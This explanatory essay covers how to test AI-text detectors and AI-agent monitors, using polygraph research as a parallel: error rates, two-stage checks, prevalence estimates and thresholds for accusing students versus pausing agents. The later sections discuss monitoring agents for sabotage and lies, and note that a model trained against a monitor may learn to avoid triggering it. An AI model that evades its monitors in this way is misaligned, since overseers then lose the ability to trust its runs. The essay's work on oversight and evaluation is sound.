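The National Research Council recommended that no agency rely on a lie-detection technique until independent scientists have evaluated it. Its own committee had trouble evaluating software that the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University had developed to score polygraph charts. The laboratory said the software had tested well on criminal cases. It gave the committee the program but not enough documentation to check its claims, and said some of the material was proprietary or unfinished. The committee concluded that the software would probably do much worse on new groups of people.

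Something similar happened with Binoculars, an open-source AI-text detector. Its inventors reported that it caught over 90% of AI text with a false positive rate of 0.01%. When the Mozilla Foundation ran it on a public collection of 990,000 human and 340,000 AI texts, it caught 43% of the AI texts and had a false positive rate of about 0.7%, 70 times the reported rate. Much of the AI text came from older models, which may explain some of the misses but not the false positives. Cutting the texts to the length that suits Binoculars best lowered the false positive rate only to 0.4%. The inventors may still have reported their results correctly, since Binoculars flagged hardly any of the older manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study. A false positive rate measured on one collection therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

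Governments have begun to organize outside tests. NIST (2025) ran a pilot study that evaluated both text generators and detectors, and NIST (2026) set out a new challenge in which some teams try to produce text that passes for human writing. Other recent documents cover testing AI systems in general rather than detectors or monitors. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft framework for organizations that design their own evaluations, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) adapts existing software-testing standards.

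The closest thing to a standard for detecting AI text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). AI companies that sign this voluntary code agree to watermark their models' output, except for very short text, and to provide a way to detect the watermark. Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* reports that the first draft listed low false positive and false negative rates among its criteria, but nobody can test whether a rate is "low" without a numerical threshold. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there are no common benchmarks yet. For now, companies can rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities may review.

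The code also states that watermarks are less reliable in free-form text and may give misleading results. It therefore lets companies restrict detectors for such text to verified experts. Universities count as experts, so they may get access to a tool withheld from the general public as too unreliable.

An update to a detector can change both of its error rates, so the old results no longer apply. Testers should name the version they used, as Epoch AI did with Pangram 3.3.2. A new AI model affects only the miss rate, so testers need new AI texts but can reuse their human-written ones. Retesting takes little work for a university that has already collected human-written texts, as long as it keeps them out of the detector's training data.

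A company that signs the European code can replace its detection tool only with one that works at least as well and still recognizes older watermarks. The company must also let users download a signed record of each result that includes the time and identifies the tool. A student accused because of a commercial detector's result needs the same kind of record to find out which version flagged the essay and whether anyone has tested that version.

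### Showing that the score adds something

An accurate detector is of little use if it only provides information people already have. The National Research Council found no study that measured whether adding a polygraph test to background checks or interviews made decisions more accurate. Security officials told its committee that the polygraph revealed more than those other methods did, but that could have been because people confessed when they believed the machine worked.

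To test an AI-text detector, researchers could give teachers essays of known origin, along with each student's earlier work, and show the detector's scores to one group of teachers but not another. If the teachers who saw the scores made no fewer mistakes than those who didn't, the scores didn't help. A third group could see made-up scores, similar to the council's proposal to compare a real polygraph with a bogus one. If made-up scores led as many students to admit using AI as real scores did, those admissions would not be evidence that the detector works.

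Monitors should also be tested for how much they add to the monitors already in use. Suppose a language model that reads logs catches 90 of 100 bad runs, and a probe catches 80. If the language model also caught 78 of those 80, adding the probe catches only two more bad runs, and the company also has to deal with the probe's false alarms.

Some universities might keep a detector mainly to deter cheating. The testing standards also require anyone who recommends a test for an indirect benefit to give evidence of that benefit, so these universities would need to show that students cheat less when they know about the detector.

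### Two-stage testing

Most positive mammograms are false alarms, because few of the women tested have cancer. Doctors use them anyway because they can follow up with a more accurate test, a biopsy. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, so it said an agency that insists on polygraph screening should use a failed test only to trigger a detailed investigation, never as a basis for punishment. At the Department of Energy, these investigations almost always cleared people who had admitted nothing during the test.

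The arithmetic of two stages looks very attractive. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and a second test wrongly confirms 5% of those, only 0.05% of honest students fail both:

combined false positive rate = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. If a detector flags 100 of 10,000 human essays, an independent second test with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly confirm five of them. But if the second test is another detector that also mistakes plain prose for AI writing, it might confirm 60. The combined false positive rate would then be 0.6%, not much better than the first detector's 1%. The seven detectors in the 2023 study of English learners seem to have shared a weakness like this.

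Testers therefore need to measure the second test's error rate on human essays that the first test has already flagged. To show that this rate is below 5%, they need the second test to make no mistakes on 60 such essays. Flagged human essays are rare, so finding 60 means running about 6,000 human essays through the first test. Showing directly that the combined error rate is below 0.05% would also take about 6,000 human essays.

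Requiring both tests to agree also lets more guilty people through. If each catches 90% of AI-written essays independently, together they catch 81%.

Second opinions from people can lack independence too. The National Research Council notes that examiners who see one another's scores will agree more often but probably judge less accurately as a group. For the same reason, under the AERA, APA and NCME standards, researchers can't treat the judgments of experts who have conferred as independent. A lecturer's second opinion on a flagged essay is worth more if the lecturer doesn't know that a detector flagged it.

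### Follow-up tests for essays and AI runs

Essays have better follow-up tests than polygraph charts do, because a teacher can look at how the student wrote the essay. The testing standards mention successive drafts and electronic records of revisions as evidence of how someone wrote a text. A file history in which an argument changes over several days is hard to explain if a chatbot wrote the essay. But a cheat can retype AI text slowly, and an honest student may have written everything in one evening. A university that wants to rely on drafts should tell students before the course begins to keep them.

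A teacher can also question the student about the essay, or ask for a new one on a similar topic under supervision. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and that the detector flags 90 of them and 9 of the 900 written by students. Suppose also that questioning exposes 80% of the cheats and makes 5% of honest students look guilty. About 72 cheats and, on average, fewer than one honest student would then fail both tests, so more than 99% of the accusations would be correct.

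These rates are invented, and questioning could be much less reliable. If it made 30% of the honest students look guilty, perhaps because they were frightened, about 96% of the accusations would be correct. A university should therefore measure how often honest students fail the questioning, just as it measures the detector's errors.

Testing companies also separate suspicion from proof. ETS, which runs the GRE, reserves the right to review questionable scores but says it cancels them only with substantial evidence that they are invalid.

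When a detector flags an AI agent's run, an engineer can read the log or run the task again. Reruns show how the model tends to behave, so they can't clear a particular run. If a model cheats on 1% of its attempts at a task, 20 reruns have an 82% chance of showing no cheating. To find out what happened in the flagged run, the engineer has to read its log.

### Learning from use

The National Research Council found that agencies with polygraph screening programs did not keep records in a form that could show how accurate the tests were. It suggested that they document each test and what they later learned about the person. A university could keep similar records on flagged essays, but it would learn only how many flags were correct. It would also have to check some unflagged essays to estimate how many AI-written ones the detector missed.

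Suppose a university's detector flags 500 of 10,000 essays, and follow-up tests confirm that AI wrote 400 of those 500. The university then applies the same tests to a random sample of 300 of the 9,500 unflagged essays and finds that AI wrote six.

1. Six out of 300 is 2%, which suggests that about 190 of the unflagged essays are AI-written.
2. The detector therefore caught 400 of about 590 AI-written essays, a sensitivity of 68%.
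3. It wrongly flagged 100 of about 9,410 human essays, a false positive rate of 1.1%.

With only six cases in the sample, the true sensitivity could be from about 49% to 85%. The university could narrow this range by sampling more heavily from essays that scored just below the threshold, where it would probably find more of the missed cases. It would then have to give each of those essays less weight when calculating sensitivity.

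The people checking the essays shouldn't know which ones the detector flagged. Otherwise they may look harder at those, and the detector will seem more accurate than it is. Confessions distort polygraph field studies in much the same way. The university also has to tell students that it questions some of them at random, so that they don't take an invitation as an accusation.

AI developers can use the same method on their agents' logs. They can also plant known misbehavior among ordinary runs without telling the reviewers, which tests both the monitor and the people who check its alarms.

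### Estimating how much of a collection is AI-written

A journal editor may want to know what share of recent submissions AI wrote, without accusing any particular author. This is much easier, because the editor can correct for errors without knowing which verdicts are wrong. The editor can use the same formula that gives the base rate behind Turnitin's flags, subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate.

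Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 12% of 100,000 articles. The estimated share of AI-written articles is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 12.8%. The detector has wrongly flagged about 1,700 human-written articles and missed about 2,600 AI-written ones, but these errors don't bias the estimate because the formula accounts for both error rates. If an editor accused the author of every flagged article, about one accusation in seven would be false.

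The method works despite errors only if the editor knows the error rates. The table shows how the estimate changes when the true rates differ from the ones the editor assumed.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Estimated AI share if the detector flags 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 13.9% |
| 80% | 2% | 12.8% |
| 80% | 3% | 11.7% |
| 40% | 2% | 26.3% |

In the bottom row, the detector often misses text from a new language model. An editor who still assumed 80% sensitivity would report less than half the true share.

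The correction also fails when AI text is rare. If the detector flagged only 2.5% of the articles, the estimate would be 1.9% with a false positive rate of 1%, 0.6% with a rate of 2%, and zero with a rate of 2.5%. The editor can measure the false positive rate by running the detector on articles the journal published before ChatGPT. To compare authors from different countries, the editor would have to measure it for each country, because a difference in false positive rates could otherwise look like a difference in AI use.

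### Do these requirements let too much through?

Strict requirements let more cheats go undetected, but they can prevent even more false accusations. Suppose that AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays. At a lenient threshold, a detector catches 950 of them and wrongly flags 180 honest students. At a strict threshold, it catches 800 and wrongly flags nine. The strict threshold misses 150 more AI-written essays but avoids 171 false flags, which seems worthwhile if a false accusation is at least as bad as a missed cheat.

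The best detectors miss much less. When Jabarian and Imas capped false positives at 0.5%, Pangram still missed at most 0.4% of the AI passages. The objection is stronger for text that people have disguised or that comes from a model the detector doesn't recognize. But lowering the threshold enough to catch such text could also flag many more honest writers.

Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026), a legal critique of the European code, accepts that detectors that work without a watermark are currently unreliable. It objects to the code making them optional, because they may be the only remedy against people who remove watermarks or use models that never add them. If nobody could use such a detector until it met every requirement, people who spread disinformation would benefit.

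The requirements limit what anyone may do because of a flag, but they don't forbid running the detector. The Mozilla Foundation suggests that a platform could use a flawed detector to choose accounts for further investigation. Similarly, a teacher can use an unproven detector to decide which students to talk to, as long as the teacher drops the matter when a student explains the essay well. Some students who cheated will learn their essays well enough to pass that conversation. A university that can't accept this could use supervised exams instead, which would also catch people the detector misses.

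### Accusing a person and pausing an AI system

How sure somebody should be before acting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is a true one, C the harm of acting against an innocent case, and H the harm of ignoring a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × H. Acting is therefore better when:

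p > C / (C + H)

If punishing an honest student is 100 times as bad as missing a cheat, the university needs to be more than 99% sure a student cheated before punishing them. If an act of sabotage does 1,000 times as much harm as delaying an AI agent for an hour, the company should pause the agent whenever the chance of sabotage is above 0.1%. A monitor whose alarms are right only 8% of the time easily meets that threshold. The National Research Council advised against using such calculations to set policy on polygraph screening, because reasonable people put very different values on the harms. But these two thresholds are so far apart that the exact values hardly affect the conclusion that the university needs much stronger evidence than the company.

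| | Accusing a person | Pausing an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Most important error | False positives | Misses |
| Acceptable false positive rate | Perhaps 0.1%, shown separately for each group | Low enough for staff to check every alarm |
| Evidence of sensitivity | Enough to make the detector worth using | Tests on many kinds of planted misbehavior |
| Follow-up | Before any penalty | After the pause |

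A pause can do harm. Stopping an agent halfway through a repair to a hospital's computer system could do more damage than letting it finish, so a company has to work out how much harm a pause could do for each task. If the company blames an engineer or closes a customer's account because of an alarm, it is accusing a person and needs the stronger evidence.

Trusting an AI system because a monitor raised no alarm also requires strong evidence, but about the monitor's miss rate rather than its false alarm rate. By the same 3/n rule, if a monitor catches all of 300 planted lies, its miss rate for lies of that kind is probably below 1%. The result provides little evidence about kinds of lies that nobody thought to plant. It also doesn't apply to a model that developers have since trained against the monitor, because the model may have learned to avoid triggering it.
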